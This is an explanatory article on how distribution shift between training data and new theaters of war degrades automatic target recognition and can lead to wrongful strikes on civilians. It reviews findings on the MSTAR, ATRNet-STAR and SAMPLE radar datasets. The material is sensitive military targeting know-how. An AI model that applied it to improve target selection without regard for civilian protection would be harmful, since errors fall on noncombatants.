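# Distribution shift between training data and new theaters of war as a source of wrongful targeting

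## What distribution shift is and how it can lead to a wrongful strike

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that engineers use to train and test a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. It affects spam filters and hospital software as much as weapons. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organization RAND for the US Air Force, says that distribution shift can significantly limit AI's usefulness to a military, though the study's own data were records of network intrusions and malware, not images of military targets.

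Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds and classifies possible military targets in images or other sensor data. An ATR model learns from recordings made in a particular place, season and war. Armies then use the model in another theater of war, with different terrain, weather, population and enemy equipment. The model may be much less accurate there but still assign high confidence to its classifications, so an operator may see a farm truck labeled as a rocket launcher.

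### From a labelled image to a strike

An automatic target recognition (ATR) model is trained on a large collection of drone video, infrared frames or radar returns. People draw a box around each vehicle or person and label what it is. From these labeled images, the model learns signatures, which are the patterns by which a sensor recognizes an object, such as its shape, heat or radar return.

A model can only sort things into the classes its builders picked. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into one class, "vehicle", so that models trained on civilian pictures could be tested on military scenes. That is reasonable for a comparison, but a detector built this way doesn't separate military vehicles from civilian ones, so a person or another system has to work out which of them an army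 may attack.

Developers usually split labelled data into three sets, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) explain the purpose of each in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters until its outputs come close to the labels. Developers use the validation set during training to check that the model isn't just memorizing its examples. They hold back the test set until the end, and the model's performance on it is the score they report to buyers. If developers keep going back to the test set, that score becomes unrealistic even before the model is used in a new theater.

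In use, the detector takes a new, unlabeled image x and returns a list of detections. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write this list as f(x) = {(b, c, s)}, where each object has a box b, a class c and a confidence score s. The detector first extracts visual features, then proposes regions that might contain an object, and finally classifies each region and tightens the box around it.

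The operators then set a threshold, such as 0.8, and the software shows them only the detections that score above it. A lower threshold finds more of the enemy's vehicles but raises more false alarms. The score looks like a probability, but it can be read as one only if the model is calibrated, meaning that detections scored 0.9, for example, are correct about nine times in ten. A model that is calibrated on the old data may not be calibrated in a new theater, and a threshold chosen on that data may also be a bad choice there.

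The effect of a false detection that passes the threshold depends on the type of system. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) distinguish autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets themselves, from decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people. The Pentagon's Project Maven is the best-known decision-support system. A false detection leads directly to harm in an autonomous weapon, but in a decision-support system it does harm only if someone acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on how much time the person has and what other evidence is available. Bruun and Bo note that the speed and scale of these systems leave users less time to catch a mistake.

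### Three ways in which a new theater differs

Let x stand for the image of an object and y for what the object is, here either military or civilian. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, for example a long green shape under trees that is in fact an army truck. There are two ways to factor it:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift as any change in the joint distribution of x and y, so that p_old(x, y) ≠ p_new(x, y). Here p(y|x) is the chance that an object that looks like x is military, p(x|y) describes what military or civilian objects look like, and p(y) is the share of each. The kinds of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution changes.

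In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, an army might train a model on trucks in a desert and then use it in a snowy forest. What counts as a truck hasn't changed, so a perfect model would lose no accuracy, but real models lose a good deal because they have learned p(y|x) only where they had examples. Castro and colleagues note that there are no guarantees about variation missing from the training data.

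Models also learn the wrong cues. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that a network for recognizing vehicles in radar images scored 96.8% on the scenes in its training data and 22.8% on new scenes. With the vehicles removed from the images, it still scored 75.6% on the old scenes but only 6.9% on the new ones, which means that much of its apparent skill came from recognizing the ground. Reliance on the background doesn't fully explain the poor performance on new scenes, because removing the background and keeping the vehicle raised accuracy there only to 30.8%.

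Prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, when an army moves its model from a front line to a city full of ordinary traffic, military and civilian vehicles may look the same as before, but a smaller share of them are military. If the new share is known, the correction is simple. *Shift Happens* uses Bayes' theorem: it multiplies each old probability p(y|x) by p_new(y)/p_old(y) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

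Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it as the case where the labelling changes but p(x) does not. For example, soldiers may begin to travel in white civilian vans. The vans look exactly as before, but some of them are now lawful targets. The reverse happens when villagers take over trucks that a retreating army left behind. This is probably the worst of the three shifts for a vision model because nothing in the picture has changed, so software that watches for out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike anything in the training data) has nothing to flag. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to the medical version, in which two hospitals would label the same scan differently, unless someone can say how the labelling changed.

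A move to a new theater will rarely involve only one of these kinds of shift, because the weather, the population and the enemy's habits usually change together. The definitions are most useful for asking which repairs could work.

### What a test score covers

A model that scores 97% on its test set has earned something, and it helps to be exact about what. If the test set holds 10,000 images drawn independently from p_old(x, y), then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the model's true error rate with at least 95% probability. (Ten thousand frames of the same few trucks are not independent, so the real margin for drone video is often wider.)

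The "true error rate" in that statement is an average over p_old. The inequality does not bound the error rate in the new theater, which is an average over p_new. In general, the two error rates can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Estimating that distance requires labelled examples from the new theater, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Castro and colleagues write that performance after the change can be arbitrarily poor without some assumption about how the theaters differ.

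Theorists have found somewhat more useful bounds for plain classification. In one, the error in the new setting is at most the sum of the error in the old setting, a measure of the distance between the two settings, and the error of the best single model for both. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that such results do not carry over to detectors. The later stages of a detector work on regions that its earlier stages proposed, so their inputs shift whenever the model changes. The usual detection score also depends on how the detections rank against each other rather than on a sum of separate errors.

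The test set should cover many terrains, but an overall score can then hide the risk to people in any one theater. If ten theaters are equally represented in the test set, a model that is always right in nine and right half the time in the tenth scores 95% overall.

Safety engineers handle this by writing down an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they claim the system is safe. Hodge and colleagues say that nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside it. Their example is a sign-reading car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. They also warn that the data may cover some of the domain poorly, so staying within the written limits does not prove that the system is safe. These limits are harder to write for war. In a report for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel called the failures of autonomous systems "known unknowns",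 meaning that people can be sure failures will happen but cannot say in advance what they will be.

### One classifier, three sets of traffic

Suppose a classifier correctly marks 95% of military vehicles as targets and wrongly marks 2% of civilian ones. A commander most needs to know its precision, the share of marked vehicles that really are targets. Precision depends on both of those rates and on the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the traffic. The counts below are for 10,000 vehicles, using figures chosen for illustration.

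| | 1 in 5 is military | 1 in 100 is military | 1 in 100, and false alarms rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles marked | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 160 of 8,000 | 198 of 9,900 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Precision | about 92% | about 32% | about 9% |
| Overall accuracy | about 97% | about 98% | about 90% |

The classifier and its error rates are the same in both columns. Its overall accuracy is slightly higher in the second, yet two in three of its marks there are wrong. A mark multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, which raises odds of 1 to 4 to about 12 to 1, but raises odds of 1 to 99 to only about 1 to 2.

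In the last column the terrain has changed as well, and the classifier now marks civilian vehicles five times as often. More than nine in ten of the vehicles it marks are civilian, but a program manager who tracks overall accuracy still sees 90%.

The Bayes correction deals with the second column. Suppose the model's scores were well calibrated when 1 in 5 vehicles was military. If only 1 in 100 is military in the new theater, a vehicle that the model scores at 90% should instead get about 27%, and it would no longer pass a threshold of 0.8. But the correction requires the new share of military vehicles. Unlike a hospital, which can take the prevalence of a disease from an epidemiological survey, a military has no survey of enemy vehicles that would supply this figure.

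Pure prevalence shift is also somewhat idealized. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that, in medicine, the prevalence of a disease's causes varies between places. Similarly, the class "military vehicle" may be mostly tanks in one war and mostly pickups in the next. The model does not find both equally well, so the 95% is unlikely to hold in the new war.

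Analysts could try to estimate the new share of military vehicles by working backwards from the model's marks, using its known error rates. Castro and colleagues mention a method of this kind. It fails on the last column, where the software marks 1,085 of 10,000 vehicles. An analyst who trusts the old rates solves 0.95p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.1085, finds that about 9.5% of the vehicles are military, and concludes that precision is about 83%, when it is actually 9%. The analyst has mistaken a change in appearance for a change in prevalence. This mistake is hard to avoid because, under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), nobody can tell prevalence shift from covariate shift by looking at the data alone.

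### Wrongful targeting and its two routes

Wrongful targeting means selecting or striking a person or object that is not a lawful target, or failing to notice protected people beside a lawful target. Most errors an ATR model makes are not wrongful targeting. The model may overlook a tank, mistake one type of tank for another, draw a box two meters too wide, or mark a tractor that an analyst rejects a moment later. These errors waste time and sometimes lead to soldiers' deaths, and engineers count them in the same tables as errors that lead to wrongful targeting, but no civilian has become a target. The error with the tractor becomes wrongful targeting when someone puts the tractor on the target list or an autonomous weapon selects it.

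A strike is "wrongful" in this sense because of what it hits, whether or not anyone is guilty. A commander might take every feasible precaution and still hit a bakery. Bruun and Bo set out the legal principles that such errors put at risk: distinction between military and civilian objects, proportionality of civilian harm to military gain, and precautions in attack, which include doing everything feasible to verify a target. The definition excludes some civilian deaths, such as those caused when a bomb's guidance fails and it lands on the wrong street.

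People also choose wrong targets without the help of software. The New York Times, drawing on the US military's own files on its airstrikes, described observers who mistook civilian rescuers hurrying toward a fresh bombing site for Islamic State fighters. The Times attributed such cases to confirmation bias. A wrongful strike in a new theater is therefore not in itself evidence of distribution shift, even if the attackers had automatic target recognition (ATR). One has to show that the model's output was wrong and that it affected the decision.

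Bruun and Bo describe two ways a biased system can harm civilians, both of which can result from distribution shift. In one, the system mistakes a civilian or civilian object for a threat. Their hypothetical example is a model trained to treat groups of armed men as targets, then used in a place where men carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate. This is concept shift, since the same appearance means something different in the new place. They expect the risk to be greatest where fighters wear no uniform and the system has to rely on behavior.

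The system can also fail to detect civilians at all. Bruun and Bo give the example of a tool that estimates who is present around a target but was built on data with few people in wheelchairs. The tool may leave out people in wheelchairs, and planners then assess the attack as though those people were not there.

The structure of detectors makes this second failure hard to repair in later stages. Deshmukh and colleagues express a detector's output as an integral over the regions b that it proposes, p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|b, x) p(b|x) db, where y now stands for the boxes and classes it reports. If a change of terrain means that the detector never proposes the region where a person is standing, then p(b|x) is close to zero there, and the classifier in the next stage cannot detect the person however much it is improved. Detectors also miss objects in peacetime. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can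 Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) lists missed detections among four general kinds of crash involving self-driving cars in San Francisco, where these cars have done much of their driving.

Precision does not capture the second route. If the software marks a real military truck but misses the family sheltering behind it, the mark still counts as correct in every column of the table above. Operators can reduce false alarms from the first route by raising the threshold, but this can make the second route more likely. If the same threshold governs the detection of people, the software will stop showing faint and half-hidden people as well as the tractors.

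### Why the failure can go unnoticed

During operations, the system gives little warning that its accuracy has fallen. One way to estimate a model's accuracy without labels is to average its confidence scores. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyzes estimates of this type for detectors that separate targets from clutter, and concludes that they tend to be too high under distribution shift. Engineers call a loss of accuracy that the system's own outputs do not reveal "silent failure". A missed civilian is even harder to notice, because the system produces no box or score that someone could check later.

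The alternative is to find out what the weapon hit, but often nobody inspects the site. *In Search of Answers*, a study by researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, analyzed 228 US military investigations into alleged civilian casualties. The military had inspected the site in only 16% of them, The Intercept (2020) reported. Priyanka Motaparthy, who co-wrote the study, said that investigators without physical evidence may fail to understand exactly what the attack hit. Site inspections are presumably even rarer for strikes that drew no allegation.

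The US capacity to check has since shrunk. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by the 2025 deadline the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. It also found that the department had stopped funding the data platform for that work and had lost or reassigned many of the staff. A Pentagon spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions on the program were pending and that the department remained committed to minimizing civilian harm.

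The same week, Adm. Brad Cooper, who oversees US operations in the war with Iran, told senators that he knew of one incident with civilian casualties in more than 13,600 strikes, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars had recorded more than 300 such incidents. Asked about reports of strikes on 22 schools and several hospitals, Cooper replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that." We can't tell from either count how many incidents involved ATR, let alone distribution shift. But a military that can't corroborate reports of civilian harm would have trouble noticing if its software had started to fail.

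Catching a large drop in precision would take little checking. Suppose inspectors establish what ten randomly chosen marks really were. At the 92% precision of the first column, at least eight of the ten will be military about 96% of the time. At 32%, that happens about three times in a thousand. The random sample has to be drawn from all marks, including those nobody has complained about. Inspectors who go only where there are survivors to file a report can't work out how often the software is wrong.

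## MSTAR: radar target recognition tested outside its training conditions

Researchers who test a recognizer on parked vehicles know what every vehicle is, so they can measure errors that might go unnoticed in a war. Radar researchers have done this for about thirty years, mostly with one American dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Liu, Li and colleagues estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) that more than half of the studies in their field still rely on it.

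### A vehicle in a radar image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image out of radio echoes. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes received along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them. The image is much sharper than the aircraft's small antenna could produce alone, and SAR works at night and through cloud. But the image records only how strongly each spot reflects the pulses back. It therefore has no color, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that it also lacks a vehicle's complete shape. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the tank blocked the radar.

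The bright points come mostly from corners and edges that face the radar. The pattern changes when the tank turns and other corners face the radar, or when the crew swings the turret, opens a hatch or straps on fuel drums. A steeper depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar looks, gives a shorter shadow.

The surroundings also affect the image. The top of a tall tree can be closer to the aircraft than its base, so the top's echo arrives before the base's and the tree appears to lean toward the radar, over anything parked in front of it. Engineers call this effect layover. Even flat grassland looks different depending on the height and water content of the grass, which change how it reflects radar.

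### The collection and its two kinds of test

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded MSTAR. According to *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, a sensor from Sandia National Laboratories recorded vehicles at a resolution of one foot near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 1996. The public set has ten vehicle types: four armored personnel carriers and scout cars (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), two tanks (T-62 and T-72), the 2S1 self-propelled gun, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

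In the standard test, engineers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) defines these standard operating conditions as having test vehicles with the same serial numbers and configurations as the training vehicles. The test images therefore show the same vehicles, on much the same grass, from an angle two degrees lower.

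Extended operating conditions differ substantially from the training conditions. The radar angle may be 30° or 45°, the T-72 may be another version with reactive armor, or the turret may be turned in a different direction. MSTAR includes eleven individual T-72s for testing under these conditions. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) warned that such changes can have a "profound impact" on a vehicle's signature.

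The early scores gave little sign of this, as papers came to report about 99% accuracy on the standard test. Liu and colleagues write that many algorithms have also reached peak performance on popular extended tests, such as those with a new angle or a different version of a vehicle.

However, the angle tests are easier than they look because the public set has steep-angle images of only four of the ten vehicle types. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, uses four types when it tests at 30°. Random guessing among four types is right a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth of the time among all ten. Partial concealment is also poorly covered. Researchers usually simulate it by setting part of an image to zero, but Liu and colleagues show that a vehicle behind a real obstacle looks different.

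The usual MSTAR score is also a poor measure of wrongful targeting, since it counts mistaking a bulldozer for a tank the same as mistaking one tank for another. In 2003 the Air Force Research Laboratory released AdaptSAPS, a test that separates these errors. It treats eight combat vehicles as targets and the truck and the bulldozer as "confusers". It also includes patches of landscape, such as small buildings, trees and rocks, that an earlier stage of software had flagged as target-like. The recognizer goes through a series of "missions" with different conditions and receives the right answer after each image so that it can adapt.

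This test is closer to what an army would need to know, but two of its assumptions are optimistic. Targets make up 30% of the images even in the mission called "target-poor", so the test never covers a place where only one vehicle in a hundred is military. The feedback is also always correct. Wise and colleagues acknowledge that human analysts would make mistakes, and after a real strike there may be no feedback.

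### Recognizing the ground instead of the vehicle

A network that scores 99% on MSTAR may be identifying some vehicles by the ground they stand on, the wrong cue described in the previous section. Images of one vehicle type in MSTAR often share a background, and although all the backgrounds are grassland, they differ enough for a network to tell them apart. Peng and colleagues compare this to a set of photographs in which every tank stands on gravel and every truck on a meadow.

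*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* reports that Schumacher and co-authors showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by relying on the ground around the vehicles. They also warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. Later researchers tried to measure how much the ground contributes, which has proved somewhat difficult.

Belloni and colleagues trained a network normally and then blanked out part of each test image. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33% with the ground blanked out, and to 27% with the vehicle blanked out. But a vehicle surrounded by black is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the fall may come from the blanking itself.

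*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* removes the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on the vehicle with little of its surroundings scored 98.5%. Either source of information is therefore enough for a high score, but these results don't show which one a network uses when it has both.

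Li and colleagues address that question with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who win something together. Here the players are the three regions of the image: the vehicle (t), its shadow (s) and the ground, which radar engineers call clutter (c). Let v be the network's score for the correct class when it receives only some of the regions and noise replaces the rest. The credit due to the ground is

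φ(c) = ⅓[v(c) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)]

Each bracket is the gain from adding the ground to some set of regions, and the weights average over every order in which one could add the three. Across eight networks, the ground's share of the credit ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%, also relied most on the ground, which got 50% of its credit against 27% for the vehicle. (The noise that replaces missing regions is unfamiliar too, so these shares are probably best read as rough.)

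The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Peng and colleagues kept each vehicle and its shadow but replaced the ground with other real ground recorded by the same sensor. Six networks that had scored 96% to 98% lost 48 to 73 percentage points, leaving the best at about 50% and the worst at about 23%. The vehicles had not changed, so this is close to a pure case of covariate shift. Changing only the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle, by 3 decibels in either direction, lowered scores by 24 to 73 points.

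These results give reason to expect recognition errors in a new theater, because the link between a vehicle type and its patch of grass exists only in the MSTAR collection. The standard test can't reveal the problem because its images have the same link.

Peng and colleagues also found a partial fix. They showed each network the same vehicle on its original ground and on blank or noisy ground, and penalized the network when its internal features differed between the two. After this training, switching to real replacement ground lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, but brighter ground still lowered it by about 20 points for some networks. The test was also easier than a new theater would be, because the replacement ground came from MSTAR's own landscape images of Alabama, and pasting in new ground does not reproduce the way a tree's radar echo can overlap a truck's.

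### A larger collection with real changes of scene

The ATRNet-STAR dataset, from China's National University of Defense Technology, lets researchers test such changes with real recordings. A drone recorded 40 types of civilian cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles in a city, a factory, woodland, a sandstone area and bare soil, from four depression angles and in two radar bands. The published total is 194,324 images, but *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* notes that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Because every vehicle is civilian, the dataset can't show how often a network would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

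Liu and colleagues trained ten networks and changed one condition at a time. Guessing would give 2.5% in most of these tests.

| What changes | Training images | Test images | Accuracy across ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard test) | Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 76% to 96% |
| Radar band | X band | Ku band | 61% to 89% |
| Polarization of the radar wave | One setting | Three others | 49% to 85% |
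| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 22% to 43% |
| Direction from which the radar views the vehicle | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 15% to 29% |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 13% to 34% |

The better networks performed fairly well when the band or polarization changed. No network performed well when the scene changed or the angle changed by a large amount, and Liu and colleagues write that they have not found a good method for either problem. The standard score is probably also a little too high, because images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

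The scene result combines two problems. The ground misleads the networks, though removing it recovers only 8 points, as the previous section described. The vehicle's own image also changes, because a building's radar shadow can weaken the vehicle's echoes and trees can add their own. Woodland was the worst case for most of the networks. ConvNeXt scored 96% on the standard test but only 4% in woodland, even though the woodland images contain only 11 of the 40 types.

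*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* tested whether pretraining on radar images instead of ordinary photographs makes a network rely more on the vehicle, as some researchers had hoped. It used SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On MSTAR images with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79% and ConvNeXt scored 73%, so SARATR-X extracted more information from the ground. The full images did not reveal this difference, because both models scored 99% on them. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored only 17%. A different training recipe might do better, since Liu and colleagues got slightly higher scores from SARATR-X than from ConvNeXt in the same scene test.

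The paper also measured how much a new depression angle reduced accuracy while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, though more images at every angle might. These figures aren't directly comparable with scores on MSTAR's angle tests, because telling 40 similar vehicles apart is much harder than telling four apart. But they suggest that success on those tests was a poor guide to how much a new angle reduces accuracy.

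An army's image library will usually cover some vehicles better than others, and the paper simulated this too. It trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60° and of the other ten at 15° only, then tested it at 60°. The network recognized the ten poorly covered types 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at 60°. It labeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 well-covered types, probably because it had learned another shortcut, which was to classify any image that looked like a 60° image as one of those 30.

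If the well-covered types were enemy vehicles and the others were local farm trucks, this shortcut would lead the network to identify farm trucks as targets. The experiment could not test this because its collection contained only civilian vehicles. The paper describes these errors as confident, but it reports only the labels the network chose, not its confidence scores.

Simulated radar images might fill some of the gaps, although they still differ from real ones. The paper's simpler proposal is to compare the angle of each new image with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle, and to pass the image to an analyst when the two are far apart. The aircraft already records the angle, so this check doesn't require a better network. The check would miss unfamiliar ground or a truck half hidden by trees, since neither changes the recorded angle.

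## SAMPLE: training on simulated targets and testing on real ones

An army preparing to fight somewhere new usually has few radar images of the equipment it will meet there. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) write in *Soft Segmented Randomization* that directly collecting radar images of foreign tanks or aircraft is nearly impossible.

Borrowing or capturing one tank solves only part of the problem, because its radar image varies so much with the viewing angle and the ground. Covering ten vehicle types from three depression angles and every half degree of the compass requires 21,600 images. Repeating this on thirty kinds of ground requires 648,000. No air force will fly that many passes, but Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) simulated that many images in under four hours on a single graphics card in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*.

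Synthetic imagery is made by simulation or generative software instead of recorded by a sensor. The sim-to-real gap is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained on synthetic imagery and then used on real sensor data. Distribution shift causes this loss too, but here the training data come from a computer program instead of an earlier war.

### How SAMPLE pairs real and simulated images

A radar simulator starts with a 3D model of a vehicle. Engineers assign a material to each surface, such as bare metal or rubber, and the software calculates how radar waves bounce off the surfaces and back to the antenna. It then adds the blur and noise of a particular radar. Kim and colleagues note that if no plans of a foreign vehicle exist, engineers can build the model from photographs, drawings and video clips.

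The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment) in 2019 to study what goes wrong when a network learns from simulated images. The dataset pairs each real image with a simulated one of the same type of vehicle from the same angle. Many of the real images come from MSTAR. The public part has about 1,300 pairs covering ten types of military vehicle.

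The laboratory's team tried to remove every avoidable difference between the simulated and measured images in each pair. The team's article, *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, describes how they used photographs and notes from the MSTAR collection to set the doors, hatches and equipment of each 3D model as they had been on the day of the measurement. They checked positions down to about 3 cm, the wavelength of the radar. The remaining differences should mostly come from simulating the radar image instead of measuring it.

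Because the simulated images are paired with real ones, a researcher can replace some share of them with their real partners and retrain the network, changing nothing else. The tests always use real images that the network has not seen. The team's network was nearly perfect when it was trained only on real images and the training and test angles were similar, but its accuracy on real images dropped dramatically when it was trained only on simulated ones.

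The team also took a network trained on real images and examined the features it extracted from the real and simulated halves of the dataset. Real and simulated images of the same vehicle type mostly fell into separate but nearby clusters. The simulated tank therefore resembled the real one, but a network could still tell them apart.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks only on simulated images, the hardest version of the problem. An ordinary network scored 64% on the real test images. They raised this to 91% by adding random noise to the training images, switching off random parts of the network during training, and using labels that were slightly less than certain. Averaging the outputs of several networks brought the best results to almost 95%.

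### What happened when the vehicles no longer matched

SAMPLE's simulated targets were carefully matched to the real ones, down to the position of their hatches, which nobody can do for enemy tanks in a real war. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) tested how much the high scores depended on this matching.

Camus and colleagues first made two changes to the real test images. They restored the vehicles' original positions, which SAMPLE's makers had shifted to match the simulated counterparts exactly. Such matching is possible only if one already knows what the vehicle is. They also added real images of other individual T-72s and BMP-2s, whose equipment differed from that of the 3D models. The training recipe that had scored 91% now scored 48%. Randomly shifting the vehicles during training helped, but the best of ten recipes still reached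 only 66%.

They then built a new training set from 3D models found on the internet and tested on MSTAR images taken from all directions. The method that had looked best on SAMPLE, at 91%, scored 20% on this test, where guessing would score 10%. Adding random shifts raised its score to 31%, but an ordinary network with the same shifts did better, scoring 43%. Several conditions changed at once in this test, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the vehicle models.

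All the networks learned their simulated images well, and Camus and colleagues write that the poor results on real ones could not have been detected during training.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from the vehicle models. The simulated bulldozer in the 2022 study was 30 cm too long, and its blade was raised while the real one rested on the ground. The simulated truck was 40 cm too long and lacked the real truck's front winch. The simulated anti-aircraft gun carried on its back a log that the engineers had mistakenly modeled as metal. Clean 3D models also lack the dents and dirt of real vehicles.

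Some of this loss would occur even with real training images. When Camus and colleagues trained a network on real images that included only one individual T-72, it recognized that tank 93% of the time and other T-72s 72% of the time. Their simulation-trained networks recognized T-72s 77% of the time. This suggests that simulated images of a tank can be as useful for training as real images of a different tank of the same type. The comparison favors simulation, however, because the network trained on real images was simpler and lacked the same training aids.

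The ground also affects a vehicle's radar image, because some waves bounce between the ground and the vehicle before returning to the antenna. In their 2026 study, Camus and colleagues measured this effect by changing only the simulated ground and testing on real MSTAR images. Accuracy was 78% when they left these bounces out and 79% when they assumed perfectly flat ground. It ranged from 82% to 86% with nine kinds of rough ground. The wetness of the ground made little difference.

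Simulated ground clutter also often has the wrong brightness and graininess, which Kim and colleagues consider a main cause of the gap. In the 2022 study, an ordinary network with random shifts scored 43% when the simulated clutter was about as bright as in MSTAR, but 26% when it was much darker. An army rarely knows how bright the clutter should be for a place where it hasn't flown its radar.

The simulator's approximations also affect how well a network recognizes real targets. Calculating the radar echoes exactly would take too long for thousands of images, so programmers simplify the physics in different ways. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, gave two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, the same 3D models and materials. Networks trained on MOCEM's images scored 81% on real images, and those trained on Salsa's scored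 86%.

### Ways of narrowing the gap

Domain randomization means varying whatever the engineers don't know, such as the brightness of the ground, so widely that the network stops relying on it. Kim and colleagues describe an image as a combination of features that real and simulated images share, Z_shared, and features peculiar to one source, Z_specific. With Y as the vehicle type, the aim is for the network to learn only the relation

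P(Z_shared, Y) = ∫ P(Z_shared, Z_specific, Y) dZ_specific

The integral averages over the source-specific features. Engineers approximate it by giving each training image a random background, noise level and so on, independently of the vehicle type. If tanks and trucks both appear on every kind of ground, the ground no longer helps the network tell them apart. This removes the shortcut that networks learned from MSTAR's grass, at least for the kinds of ground included in training.

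Camus and colleagues measured the gains from this and other methods in 2022. Each row below adds something to the row above, and all scores are for models trained only on simulated images and tested on real MSTAR ones. The ranges in the first two rows cover the scores with a poor and a good guess at the brightness of the ground.

| Training method | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 19% to 24% |
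| Random shifts of the vehicle's position | 26% to 43% |
| Random ground, sensor noise, resolution and missing bright points | 50% |
| Adversarial training | 67% |
| Larger network | 73% |
| Averaging over several networks and shifted copies of each test image | 75% |

Randomization added 25 points to the poor guess but only 7 to the good one, so it helps most when the new place is poorly known. Adversarial training added another 16 points. It alters each training image slightly in the way that most increases the network's error, so the network learns not to depend on small details.

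Another approach is image translation, in which software makes simulated images look more real. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, one network learns to alter the simulated images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Camus and colleagues report that one translation method, which did not use a GAN, led to only 55% accuracy, while two studies with GANs reached almost 95%. These percentages come from different tests, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the methods.

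A more basic problem in a new theater is that translation software needs real images to train on. In one of the GAN studies, it could not improve simulated images of vehicle types it had not been trained on. Translation therefore works best for vehicles that an army already has real radar images of, and these need simulation least.

Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment*, processed both simulated and real images to make them more alike. They removed grainy speckle, reduced the number of brightness levels and transferred clutter from one kind of image to the other. This improved recognition when the network had no real training images.

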